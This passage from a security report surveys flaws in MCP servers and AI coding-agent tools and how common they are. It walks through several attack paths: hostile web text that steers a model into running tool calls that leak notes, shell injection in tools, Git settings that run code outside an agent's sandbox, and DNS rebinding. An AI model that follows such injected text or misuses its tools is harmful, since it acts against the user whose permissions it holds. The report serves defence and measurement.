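| The author of a web page that an assistant reads | Publish text | Commands on the reader's computer |

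The web page's author can succeed even if the MCP server runs locally behind a firewall and accepts no connections from the network, because the assistant fetches the author's text and passes it to the server. Langflow's flaws, by contrast, became dangerous to operators who put the program on a public address.

The tool is then a confused deputy, the term that David C applied to language models. In the usual example, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code, runs on a shared computer and also keeps the billing records there. A user asks the compiler to save its output to the billing file. The user doesn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler does, so it overwrites the records.

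On the path from the web page, the model and the tool are both confused deputies. The model uses the user's permission to call tools on behalf of the article's author, and the tool uses the user's permissions on the computer on behalf of whoever chose the search term. Even with the shell removed, the model could search the notes for "password" and put the result somewhere the stranger can read it. No check on the argument would help, because "password" is a valid search term. The user can limit the damage by keeping private notes out of the folder the tool searches.

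### A value, a query and a program

Three real flaws differ mainly in how much the developer lets the model write. In ios-simulator-mcp the model supplies a few values, in LangChain it writes a database query, and in llama_index it wrote a Python program.

**ios-simulator-mcp (CVE-2025-52573).** This MCP server lets a model operate a simulated iPhone on a developer's computer, and its `ui_tap` tool taps the screen. GitHub Advisory Database's *iOS Simulator MCP Command Injection allowed via exec API* (2025) reproduces the code, which declares the two screen coordinates as numbers but the press duration and device identifier as text. The server inserted all four values into a shell command, so a caller could add another command after the press duration. NVD's *CVE-2025-52573 Detail* lists the flaw as CWE-78, fixed in version 1.3.3.

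According to the advisory, an attacker could put shell characters in any of the four arguments. This seems wrong for the coordinates, because a server that enforces its schema will reject anything except a number. Declaring the length of the press as a number would have made that argument safe too, but the identifier would still have needed separate protection. Running the command without a shell would protect all four.

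The advisory attributes the danger to prompt injection, but doesn't include a web page or document that caused a model to make the call. It refers to Snyk's earlier demonstration instead. The code is clearly flawed, and prompt injection could plausibly cause a model to make the call, but that step is still an assumption.

**LangChain (CVE-2024-8309).** LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` answers questions about a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. If someone asks who works on project 7, the model might write this query in Cypher, the database's query language:

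```
MATCH (p:Person)-[:WORKS_ON]->(:Project {id: 7}) RETURN p.name
```

The model writes a query, the program runs it, and the model turns the result into an answer. An attacker can word a question so that the model writes a query that deletes records or returns confidential ones. The CVE Program's *SQL Injection in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024) describes this flaw in version 0.2.5 as SQL injection through prompt injection, although the query language is Cypher.

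Parameterised queries, the usual fix for SQL injection, don't help here. They keep a value from changing a query that a developer wrote, but the model writes the whole query. A developer could write a fixed set of queries and let the model fill in only the project number. Parameters would then work, but users could no longer ask about anything the developer hadn't anticipated.

LangChain keeps the flexible design and requires developers to turn on an option called `allow_dangerous_requests`. By turning it on, developers acknowledge the risk but don't reduce it. The accompanying note recommends using a database account with only the permissions it needs. A read-only account can't delete anything, but it can still reveal whatever it can read. LangChain's *Build a Question Answering application over a Graph Database* warns that narrow permissions will reduce the risks but not eliminate them.

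Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* gives this flaw a severity score of 4.9 and lists NVD's score as 9.8. Red Hat justifies its lower score on two grounds: LangChain's documentation requires developers to restrict access, and an attacker needs an exposed service that accepts questions. The second reason is better, because an analyst who queries their own database gains nothing from the flaw, while a stranger using a public chatbot may gain a lot. The first is weaker because a warning in the documentation protects people only if their developers followed it.

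**llama_index (CVE-2023-39662).** llama_index is a library for connecting models to data, and its `PandasQueryEngine` component answers questions about tables. The model wrote Python code to calculate the answer, and the library ran it with `exec`, which runs text as Python code. Wang and colleagues explain that the library neither validated the code properly nor isolated it from the rest of the computer. If a company connected the component to a website or a Slack bot, anyone who could ask it a question might be able to run code on the company's server.

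NVD's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) scores the flaw at 9.8 and lists llama-index 0.7.13 and earlier as affected. Its one-sentence description calls `exec` a "parameter" and doesn't mention the model's role. GitHub Advisory Database's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) uses the same sentence and adds CWE-74 (injection) and CWE-94 (code injection). Someone searching these records for flaws that involve a model's output would probably miss this one.

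A developer can fix the tap tool completely without losing any functionality. The query and the program are harder to make safe because the model's text is supposed to act as instructions. The developer has to restrict what those instructions can reach or give up some of the feature.

### How many recorded flaws fit this path?

Wang's group attributed 24 of their 529 flaws to programs that trusted a model's output. The table shows where that output went:

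| Final effect | Flaws | Where the model's output went |
|---|---|---|
| Code or command injection | 11 | A Python interpreter, a shell or something similar |
| SQL injection | 5 | A database, including LangChain's graph database |
| File manipulation | 4 | A file operation |
| Cross-site scripting | 3 | A web page |
| Server-side request forgery | 1 | A request to another server |

In 16 of the 24 cases, the model's output reached an interpreter for code or queries. Output can also exploit a flaw in how a page displays it, as in the web-page cases. The chat application LoLLMs-WebUI showed text without escaping it, so a script in that text could run in the reader's browser (CVE-2024-1602).

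The study had only four flaws in plugins and tool calling, so at least 20 of these 24 flaws must be in other kinds of program. The 24 are better evidence about applications that are built around a model and run what it writes than about agent tools.

To study this question, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that remained after they excluded packages unrelated to language models. Two researchers labelled each advisory using a list of ten language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on the scale that Wang's group used.

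The most common label was supply chain, with 44 advisories. OWASP uses this label for risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has too much autonomy or too many permissions, had 20, and prompt injection had 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption had 17 each, and improper output handling had 12. Of the advisories, 37 had more than one label.

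Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, ten were also labeled improper output handling, ten excessive agency, and seven both. These seven resemble the path through `search_notes`, in which hostile text influences the model, the program doesn't check the model's output, and the tool has enough authority to do harm.

The researchers also compared the OWASP labels with the CWE numbers already on the advisories. CWE-77 (command injection) appears 11 times in the sample, and CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) appears nine times.

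| OWASP label | Advisories with the label | Also CWE-77 | Also CWE-78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | 5 | 9 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Prompt injection | 18 | 5 | 3 or fewer |
| Improper output handling | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Eight of the 11 advisories with CWE-77 are also labeled as excessive agency. If the labels were unrelated, we would expect about two (11 × 0.20), so chance is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that many of the recorded command injections are in software that lets a model run things.

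Excessive permissions didn't necessarily cause the flaws. `ui_tap` had a good reason to start the program that controls the simulator. It could run anything else only because of how it built the command, and repairing the command would remove that ability. A general-purpose shell tool is different because its developer meant to let the model run any command. The label "excessive permissions" covers both cases, but they need different repairs.

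The number of cases is also small. Eight out of 11 is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 90%. The share of advisories with excessive agency is less uncertain. It is 20% in the sample and probably between 14% and 26% in the 260 advisories.

The smaller counts can be unstable, as the two CWE columns show. All nine advisories with CWE-78 have the supply-chain label, but only five of the 11 with CWE-77 do. The two weaknesses are similar enough that some advisories list both, so this difference probably comes more from how people assigned the labels, or from chance, than from the software.

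The labels also depend on what the advisory's author wrote. Shifat and colleagues' main example of the full path is a September 2025 advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database about the package `create-mcp-server-stdio`. The package includes a tool that finds which application is using a network port. The tool pastes the port into a shell command, but its schema accepts only a number, which can't contain a semicolon. The advisory doesn't explain how hostile text would get past the schema.

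Liran Tal reported both this flaw and the one in ios-simulator-mcp, and the two advisories share most of their wording. The ios-simulator-mcp advisory even refers to `ps`, a command that the port tool runs and `ui_tap` doesn't. GitHub rates the flaw in the port tool "Critical" (9.3) and the one in `ui_tap` only "Moderate", even though `ui_tap` has the text arguments that make an attack possible. A few prolific researchers who reuse a standard report can account for a noticeable part of a small sample, and two people who agree on the labels may both be relying on the same unsupported sentence in an advisory.

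### Paths that don't depend on the model

An attacker can exploit some flaws in agent software without manipulating a model. The program mcp-remote lets applications that support only local MCP servers connect to remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser.

On Windows, mcp-remote opened the address through PowerShell, a shell. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that a malicious server could send an address containing a command, which PowerShell would then run on the user's computer. On macOS and Linux, mcp-remote used no shell, and JFrog could start programs but had little control over their arguments. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. JFrog scored the flaw at 9.6, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16.

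This attack happens while the programs are connecting, before the model has called a tool, so even a model that resisted every hostile instruction wouldn't prevent it. It also runs in the reverse direction, from server to client. Even if the server isn't malicious, someone on the same local network can alter its reply when the connection is unencrypted. Client developers therefore need to treat everything a server sends as untrusted, including technical details that users never see.

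Coding agents had a similar problem with files. Git stores settings in each project's folder, and some of them name a program for Git to run. One such setting is meant to speed up the search for changed files. Many coding agents use Git to check for changed files as soon as the user opens a project, and Git then runs whatever program that setting names.

In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this type in seven coding agents (The Hacker News, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents*, 2026). The named program ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Four of the flaws were still unpatched at publication. An attacker had to get the victim to open a copied folder, such as one from an archive or a USB stick, because an ordinary Git download doesn't include the other person's settings.

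The agents' developers had in effect trusted the project folder before asking the user whether to trust it. This mistake predates coding agents. The Hacker News cites similar flaws in Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors, which their developers fixed several years earlier. The protections people associate with AI agents, such as approving tool calls or training a model to ignore hostile text, take effect too late to help.

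Disabling the file-search setting doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) describes that setting in OpenAI's Codex, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes other Git settings that could also start a program when a user opened a project. Blocking dangerous settings one at a time, like blocking dangerous characters, works only if the developer knows all of them.

Making the agent wait for the user's approval before running Git is a simpler fix, but later changes can undo it. Anthropic added this fix to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found that a version from June 2026 again ran Git before approval.

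## How common are these flaws in agent tools?

Command injection appears to be rare among MCP servers, while settings that let strangers use a server without logging in are fairly common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official public registry, where developers list servers for others to install, and counted 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them, about two thirds, and scanned it.

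### Correcting for false alarms

The scanner compares each file with 31 text patterns that cover eight kinds of problem. A pattern for command injection can match a line that builds a shell command from a variable, but the match doesn't show where the variable's value came from. The pattern will therefore also match lines where the programmer set the value and no outsider can change it.

To measure how often the scanner was right, Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand (42 for each of the seven kinds of problem it had reported) and 120 files in which it had reported nothing, for a total of 414 items. Only 7 of the 42 command-injection findings were real, a precision of about 0.17.

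The scanner had flagged 152 servers for command injection. The correction is a single multiplication:

- Flagged share: 152 ÷ 14,353 = 1.06%
- Corrected share: 1.06% × 0.17 ≈ 0.18%
- Corrected number: 152 × 7 ÷ 42 ≈ 25 servers

A sample of 42 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%, or roughly 13 to 46 servers.

| Problem | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share | Corrected number |
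|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 (9.57%) | 0.71 | 6.83% | 981 |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 425 (2.96%) | 0.93 | 2.75% | 395 |
| Fetching any address (SSRF) | 191 (1.33%) | 0.71 | 0.95% | 136 |
| Passing the caller's login token to another service | 98 (0.68%) | 0.79 | 0.54% | 77 |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 99 (0.69%) | 0.38 | 0.26% | 38 |
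| Broader permissions than the tool needs | 127 (0.88%) | 0.24 | 0.21% | 30 |
| Command or code injection | 152 (1.06%) | 0.17 | 0.18% | 25 |

Command injection falls from fourth in the raw count to last after the correction, while unauthenticated exposure stays far ahead. To find unauthenticated exposure, the scanner checks for servers that listen on every network the computer is on, turn authentication off, or accept requests from scripts on any website. Those settings are visible in a single line, which is probably why the scanner recognises them more reliably.

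Kraishan rates exposure, token passing and command injection as high severity. After correction, about 7.6% of servers have at least one of these flaws, and exposure accounts for roughly nine tenths of that. Kraishan read the code without contacting any servers, and a setting that counts as exposure in the code may do no harm on a laptop behind a firewall.

### What the census could miss

One person did all the checking, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Kraishan counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which pushes the estimates down. The scanner read at most 40 files per repository, up to 200 kilobytes each, and only Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and configuration files. The census's eight kinds of problem don't include path traversal, the most common class in the count by Wang and colleagues.

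For these reasons Kraishan describes the corrected figures as lower bounds, and they could be far too low. Two of the 120 files without findings contained a real problem, in both cases a passed-on login token. Kraishan calls this 1.7% miss rate small, but the scanner reported nothing in at least 244,000 files. If the 120 are typical, about 4,000 of those files contain a problem it missed, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported, including false alarms.

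None of the 120 files had a missed command injection, but the sample was too small to rule out many missed cases. If one unflagged file in 200 had one, there would be more than 1,200 such files, and a sample of 120 would still contain none of them more than half the time. The census is good evidence that most of the 152 alarms were false, but much weaker evidence that only about 25 servers have the flaw.

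The scanner found no cases of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, in 14,353 servers. This is notable because researchers have demonstrated the attack many times, but a text pattern would miss disguised instructions.

### Testing live servers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to running servers instead of reading their code. In four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them. These figures exclude servers that run locally on the user's computer, which may be most MCP servers.

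The testing program submitted unusual arguments and looked for responses that suggested a flaw. Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. In one document-search tool, a test input that made a database condition always true produced a much larger response, which showed SQL injection. Another server took 11.9 seconds to handle an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a control. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the cloud provider's credentials. The delay is decent evidence that the server tried the address, but a connection that timed out could cause the same delay.

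At most 16% of the tested servers have one of the 68 flaws, since some servers may have more than one. The testing program's output gives higher numbers. It flagged 38 servers (9%) for command injection, which here includes SQL injection, and 47 for tool poisoning. Padilla hasn't measured the precision of these results. They are comparable to Kraishan's figures before correction, and the conflict over tool poisoning may come from different definitions or false alarms.

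Padilla found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers required a fixed token or a key instead, so the figure isn't the share with no authentication, although the paper sometimes uses it that way. In the third scan, Padilla counted 106 servers out of 464 (23%) that let anyone call their tools without credentials.

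The choice of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. Padilla included only servers that accepted a first request without authentication. This left out servers that returned an authentication error, which are the ones most likely to have proper logins.

Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no credentials. These tools run commands by design, so the weakness is missing authentication. Counting them as command injection would mislead programmers about what to fix.

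These counts go out of date quickly. Three days after the third scan, 193 of its 464 servers (41.6%) were no longer reachable. Kraishan compared the registry listings of 8,900 servers with more than one version and found that 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. Most of these changes were probably routine, but servers that changed while keeping the same identifier had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan explains both as signs of a loosely run project.

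### Following data from source to sink

A scanner can avoid many false alarms by checking whether outside data reaches a dangerous operation. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 39,884 MCP server repositories on GitHub, looking for command injection, path traversal and SSRF.

Their program first analyses the code without running it. It treats every argument of a tool as a source and has a list of 367 sinks, which are functions that run commands, open files or fetch addresses. It follows each argument from function to function and raises an alert if the value can reach a sink without passing a recognised defence, such as shell escaping or a check on the final path. It also identifies the tool that contains the flaw. In the first version of `search_notes`, the source would be `term` and the sink would be `subprocess.run`.

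The program then tries to trigger the flaw. It starts the server with recording code attached to the sinks and connects it to an AI agent. A language model writes a plausible request meant to make the agent call the right tool with a test value. If the agent chooses another tool, or the value never reaches the sink, the model revises the request based on what happened. A flaw counts as confirmed only when the test has a visible effect, such as creating a file.

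The agents often interfered with the tests by correcting the test values. One replaced a suspicious path with an ordinary project number, and another escaped the quotation marks that the test depended on. The path traversal took five rounds to confirm and the command injection took eight. This tendency to correct odd-looking input gives some accidental protection, but not against an attacker who can keep trying. The agents received the test requests as user messages, so the results don't show how often a hostile web page would succeed.

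Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories (0.27%). They list 66 flaws with CVE numbers: 34 command injections, 23 path traversals, 8 cases of SSRF and one that combines path traversal and SSRF. If all 106 divide in the same proportions, about 55 are command injections, which would be 0.14% of the repositories, close to the corrected 0.18% in the census. I would not give this similarity much weight, since both methods miss an unknown number of flaws.

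The program's accuracy test was somewhat biased in its favor. It found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable and raised no false alarms on 130 others that two experts had judged safe. But the program itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten were presumably among the other 63. The miss rate on those 63 would then be 16%, compared with the published 7.7% for all 130. The results also depend on the language model. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every role, the program triggered flaws in only 84 of the 130 vulnerable servers.

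### Testing tools against their own descriptions

In October 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported a much higher rate of flaws. Its numbers come from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), which describes tests on 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools.

Ananto and colleagues infer from each tool's description what the tool should refuse to do. If a tool is described as reading files within a workspace, their program passes it a path outside the workspace and checks whether it opens the file. An ordinary fuzzer would miss this flaw because the tool doesn't crash. A language model reads the descriptions and chooses which of 74 checks suit each argument, but fixed code determines whether the tool fails them. When the program can't observe a tool from the inside, it tests whether the tool accepts an input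 it should reject.

The researchers verified 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools (10%) in 118 servers (43%). The affected tools outnumber the bugs, presumably because several tools can share the same faulty code.

The share of affected servers is over 150 times the yield of Sun and colleagues, but the two studies set very different standards. Sun's group counted a flaw only if an agent delivered the test value and a visible effect followed. Ananto's group assumed that an attacker could supply any argument the schema allows, and left for later whether an agent would deliver it. They also looked for many more types of bug, including log injection (inserting false entries into a program's records).

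In this study, a "verified" bug means that a tool broke a rule its description implied. Such bugs matter because people and models rely on those descriptions. But an attacker may not be able to do harm with every bug, and a model that misread a description could infer a rule the developer never intended.

### Risky calls and unchecked findings

Some studies count code that might be dangerous without testing whether it is. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues collected listings from six online marketplaces in summer 2025. They discarded more than half as placeholders, abandoned copies or projects with no working code, which left 8,060 servers. They then searched the servers' code for functions that run commands, execute text as code, open files, make network requests or alter web pages.

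At least one such call appeared in 4,095 servers, or 51%. (The paper's introduction gives 11.2%, which doesn't match its own count.) About 1,410 servers, or 17%, contained a call that runs system commands.

These calls are often harmless. The list includes `subprocess.run`, so the repaired version of `search_notes` would count just like the original. A server that fetches weather reports needs to make network requests. The 17% is best read as the share of servers where command injection is possible at all. The confirmed rates suggest that only a small share of them have this flaw.

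*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific weaknesses in 222 Python repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. The analysis tools reported 15,962 findings, with at least one in 191 repositories (86%). Missing authorization made up 30% of the findings, exposure of sensitive information 16% and missing authentication 15%. SQL injection was fifth, at 7%.

Kumar and colleagues didn't measure the precision of these findings. A language model drafted many of the search queries, and the researchers refined them until they ran without errors, which tests their syntax and stability. The authorization results are especially doubtful for servers that run locally. Padilla explains that MCP's designers expected the operating system to keep other people from accessing a local server, so it may have no login for good reason.

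A repository counts toward the 86% if any one of its findings is real, and the affected repositories average 84 findings each, so the figure could hold even if many findings are false alarms. But the false alarms aren't independent, because a badly written query can produce the same error throughout a repository. The study gives a reasonable list of places to look, but its 86% doesn't estimate the share of servers an attacker could exploit.

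### Where the 43% comes from

The claim that about 43% of MCP servers allow command injection is widely repeated. It appears to come from *MCP Servers*, a blog post that the security company Equixly published in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. Equixly had assessed "some of the most popular" servers over a month. In the post, it doesn't say how many servers it assessed, name them or explain how it confirmed the flaws.

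The post reports that 43% of tested implementations had command injection, 30% allowed unrestricted fetching of web addresses, 22% allowed access to files outside the intended folder and 5% had other problems. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of the flaws Equixly found rather than shares of implementations. Shares of implementations would be unlikely to total 100%, since some implementations should have two flaws and some should have none. If so, 43% of the flaws were command injections, and the post doesn't give the share of implementations that had one.

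Whoff's *I Scanned 50 Open-Source MCP Servers. Here Is What I Found* also reports 43% for "command injection risk", but that figure is impossible with a sample of 50, because 43% of 50 is 21.5 servers. The post's figures of 61%, 31% and 27% for other problems are impossible for the same reason. Ananto's 118 out of 273 is also 43%, but it covers every type of bug in that study. None of the three figures supports the claim that 43% of all MCP servers allow command injection.

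### The figures side by side

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 600 and 1,650 repositories have an exploitable flaw, based on an AI-assisted search of more than 19,000 repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that the AI reported were exploitable. Most of those were SQL injection, remote code execution or path traversal.

| Study | Servers examined | Method | Result | What it counts |
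|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 from six marketplaces | Search for listed functions | 4,095 servers (51%); about 1,410 (17%) run system commands | Risky calls |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories with over 100 stars | Static analysis | 191 repositories (86%) | Suspected flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | Text patterns, corrected with a hand-checked sample | 6.83% exposed without authentication; 0.18% with command injection | Suspected flaws, minus estimated false alarms |
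| Trend Micro | Over 19,000 repositories | AI search and further checks | 600 to 1,650 repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) | Estimated exploitable flaws |
| Padilla | 414 on the public internet | Test requests, checked by hand | 68 flaws (at most 16% of servers) | Confirmed flaws |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 GitHub repositories | Data-flow analysis, then triggering through an agent | 106 flaws (at most 0.27% of repositories) | Confirmed flaws of three types |
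| Ananto and colleagues | 273 open-source servers | Fuzzing against tool descriptions | 253 bugs in 118 servers (43%) | Confirmed breaches of a tool's description |
| Equixly | Some popular servers, number not given | Security assessment | 43% command injection | Unclear, possibly shares of flaws |

The results range from 0.18% to 86%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Even among studies of exploitable flaws, Trend Micro's estimate is more than ten times what Sun and colleagues found. Some of the gap comes from SQL injection, which Sun's program doesn't look for, and some from flaws that it failed to trigger. Trend Micro also extrapolated its figure, while Sun and colleagues counted demonstrated cases.

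A few percent of MCP servers probably have an exploitable coding flaw. For command injection alone, the evidence supports a minimum of one or two servers in a thousand, but the maximum is uncertain. Unauthenticated exposure is more common, at around 7% of registered servers.

### Why injection leads among advisories

Code injection and command injection were among the most frequent weaknesses in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, but injection was the rarest problem the scanner found in the census. These findings can both be true, because an advisory count only includes flaws that somebody found, reported and published.

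Most registered servers attract little of that attention. Half of the servers in the census had no stars, and the median had one. Researchers have little reason to examine a program that nobody uses, and its author may not respond to a report. Most packages with advisories are in use, and many are large frameworks and applications rather than small MCP servers. Larger projects have more places for a flaw. In Kraishan's data, the odds of a high-severity finding roughly doubled with each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of files.

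The type of flaw also affects whether it gets an advisory. A command injection is in a particular line of code, affects certain versions and is fixed in a certain release, which are the details an advisory needs. An unsafe network setting may look like the operator's responsibility. The census figures imply about 39 exposed servers for every one with command injection (981 ÷ 25). Command injection would still appear in more advisories than exposure if each case were more than 39 times as likely to get one. That is a large difference, but it is plausible if maintainers seldom publish advisories about default settings.

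What researchers search for also affects how common a flaw appears. Sun and colleagues looked for only three types of flaw, which is partly why command injection accounts for about half of the CVE entries they list. Someone who read only those entries would think injection was widespread, even though the same search found no flaw in more than 99% of the repositories.

Many real flaws reach the advisories late or never. Equixly wrote that 45% of the development teams it contacted called the risks theoretical or acceptable, and another 25% didn't reply. When Padilla published, 49 of the 68 confirmed flaws were still being kept confidential to give developers time to fix them.

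Neither kind of count gives the probability that a particular server is flawed. An abandoned experiment counts as much in the census as a tool with thousands of users. Popularity doesn't show whether a server is safe either. Before correction, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers in the census had a high-severity finding, compared with 11.1% of all servers, but the rate did not fall steadily as popularity rose. One of the command injections that Sun and colleagues confirmed was in Bytebot, a computer-use agent with about 11,000 stars, and it allowed commands to run with full administrator rights inside the program's container.

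## What do these frequencies imply for securing agent tools?

The counts can help someone decide where to look for flaws first, but they are a poor guide to which flaws are most urgent to fix. Urgency also depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw and what they would gain, so a command injection can deserve attention before a crash even if crashes are more common.

### A simple priority calculation

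Suppose a company is about to install an MCP server whose code nobody there has read. For each kind of flaw, the company can estimate a yearly loss by multiplying the chance that the server has the flaw, the chance that somebody exploits the flaw within a year if it is there, and the cost of that exploit. The inputs below are hypothetical.

| Flaw | Chance the server has it | Chance of exploitation | Cost | Expected loss |
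|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on malformed input | 20% | 10% | $2,000 | $40 |
| No login | 7% | 20% | $50,000 | $700 |
| Command injection | 0.5% | 10% | $500,000 | $250 |

The crash is 40 times as common as the command injection, but its expected loss is about a sixth as large. The missing login comes first because it is fairly common and easy to reach.

This ranking is fragile. Each row below changes one input, although a real change would often affect several.

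| Change | Crash | No login | Command injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $700 | $250 |
| The server accepts only local connections, so the chance of exploiting the missing login falls to 0.5% | $40 | $17.50 | $250 |
| The agent reads only documents that employees wrote, so the chance of exploiting the injection falls to 0.5% | $40 | $700 | $12.50 |
| The server has no access to passwords or customer data, so the injection costs $20,000 | $40 | $700 | $10 |
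| A reviewer finds a command injection in the code | $40 | $700 | $50,000 |

The last row shows the main limit of prevalence figures. They help estimate a particular server's risk when nobody has read its code, but they stop mattering once somebody has. For example, a confirmed command injection is just as dangerous even if no other server has one.

The time each fix takes also matters. If adding a login takes 16 hours, it removes about $44 of expected loss per hour. If finding and replacing any shell calls takes one hour, it removes $250 in that hour. The company should probably start with the shell calls, even though the missing login has the larger expected loss.

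Kumar and colleagues also ranked weaknesses by more than their frequency, combining the number of findings in each repository with likelihood and severity ratings from MITRE's catalogues of weaknesses and attack patterns. This is better than a plain count, but a weakness gets the same catalogue ratings whether the server is public or runs on a laptop. Most of the 222 repositories also fell into the top two risk bands, so the bands give a reader little help in choosing between them.

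Official rankings don't have to follow frequency either. OWASP puts mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first on its list of ten MCP risks, according to Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10*, although the census found missing logins on far more servers. A stolen key can still deserve a high rank because of the access it gives.

Frequencies are more useful to people responsible for thousands of servers. Framework developers can't know who will put a server on a public network or what data it will hold. But they can see that missing logins are common, and one change to the framework's defaults will affect every new server built on it.

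### Removing a weakness by design

Some repairs make a flaw impossible, so the programmer doesn't have to predict attacks. Passing arguments as a list keeps `budget; date` as plain text, a parameterised query does the same for the name O'Brien, and the safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function. Memory-safe languages do something similar for bad memory accesses, but switching to one means rewriting the code, which is much more work.

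*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sums up the history of SQL injection and cross-site scripting as "detection lost and structure won". Parameterised queries stopped SQL injection where programmers used them, while attempts to recognise hostile queries did not. A team can enforce a safe method, for example by making its build fail whenever someone writes `shell=True`. A text search works reasonably well for this check because it has to find only one way of writing code, not every possible attack.

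Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes one such rule. It forbids client programs from using a shell to open web addresses, the step that let a malicious server run commands through mcp-remote.

These designs are less flexible. A shell can join several programs in one line, but a programmer who uses argument lists has to connect them in code. This kind of repair would also remove features that depend on the model writing the instructions, such as LangChain's database queries.

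### Safe defaults

Kraishan reports that the easiest settings to choose in current templates and frameworks leave servers exposed without a login. Kraishan therefore recommends that frameworks listen only on the local computer by default and keep authentication on unless the developer explicitly turns it off.

The protocol's own rules are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says that servers "must" check the `Origin` header, which names the website a browser's request came from, but only that local servers "should" listen on `127.0.0.1` and that servers "should" authenticate connections. A developer can therefore follow every strict requirement on that list and still publish a server with no login.

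The `Origin` check defends against DNS rebinding, an attack that can reach a server even if it accepts only local connections:

1. The user opens the attacker's website, and the browser looks up its numerical address.
2. The attacker changes the website's address record to `127.0.0.1`.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same website name. The browser now connects to the user's own computer, where the MCP server is listening.
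4. The browser lets the script read the reply, because the website's name hasn't changed.

The server can stop this by checking the `Host` header, which contains the website name the browser asked for, and rejecting requests with an unfamiliar name. The official kits for building MCP servers in Python, Go and Rust didn't do so by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) describes the flaw in the Python kit, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describes it in the Go kit before version 1.4.0. Both have a severity score of 7.6. The Rust kit didn't check the header until its own version 1.4.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*. A developer who used one of these kits could have an exposed server even if their own code had no mistakes. The Python kit's `FastMCP()` function now turns the protection on by default, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f*.

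Changing a default can break existing installations, so some developers hesitate. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an update that let administrators list the permitted hosts but kept `*`, which allows any host, as the default. The program prints a warning when it starts with that setting. This avoids disrupting anyone, but it protects only the administrators who act on the warning. Langflow's developers accepted more disruption when they turned off auto-login.

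### Limiting the damage

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. A sandbox enforces this by restricting which files, networks and system functions the program can reach. Both can help against flaws that nobody has found yet, and they are the main protection for tools that run code.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) recommends treating every tool call as potentially high-risk. It advises isolating each tool with operating-system features such as AppArmor and denying servers access to files and internal networks they don't need. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, OWASP's February 2026 guide to building MCP servers also calls them high-risk environments and recommends isolating sessions in containers.

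The case for these limits rests mostly on reasoning, since the prevalence studies didn't measure how much harm a sandbox prevents. The reasoning seems sound, but a sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, and in the coding agents with the Git flaws, the hostile program ran outside it. A sandbox also does little good if it contains the password the attacker wants.

Tight permissions take work to maintain. People complain when a missing permission breaks a feature, but not when an agent has more access than it needs, so permissions tend to grow. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker then takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use it to approve payments.

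### Checking inputs and code

A tool's schema stops little injection if it only requires an argument to be text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, includes an example called `execute_sql`, which declares its main argument like this:

```
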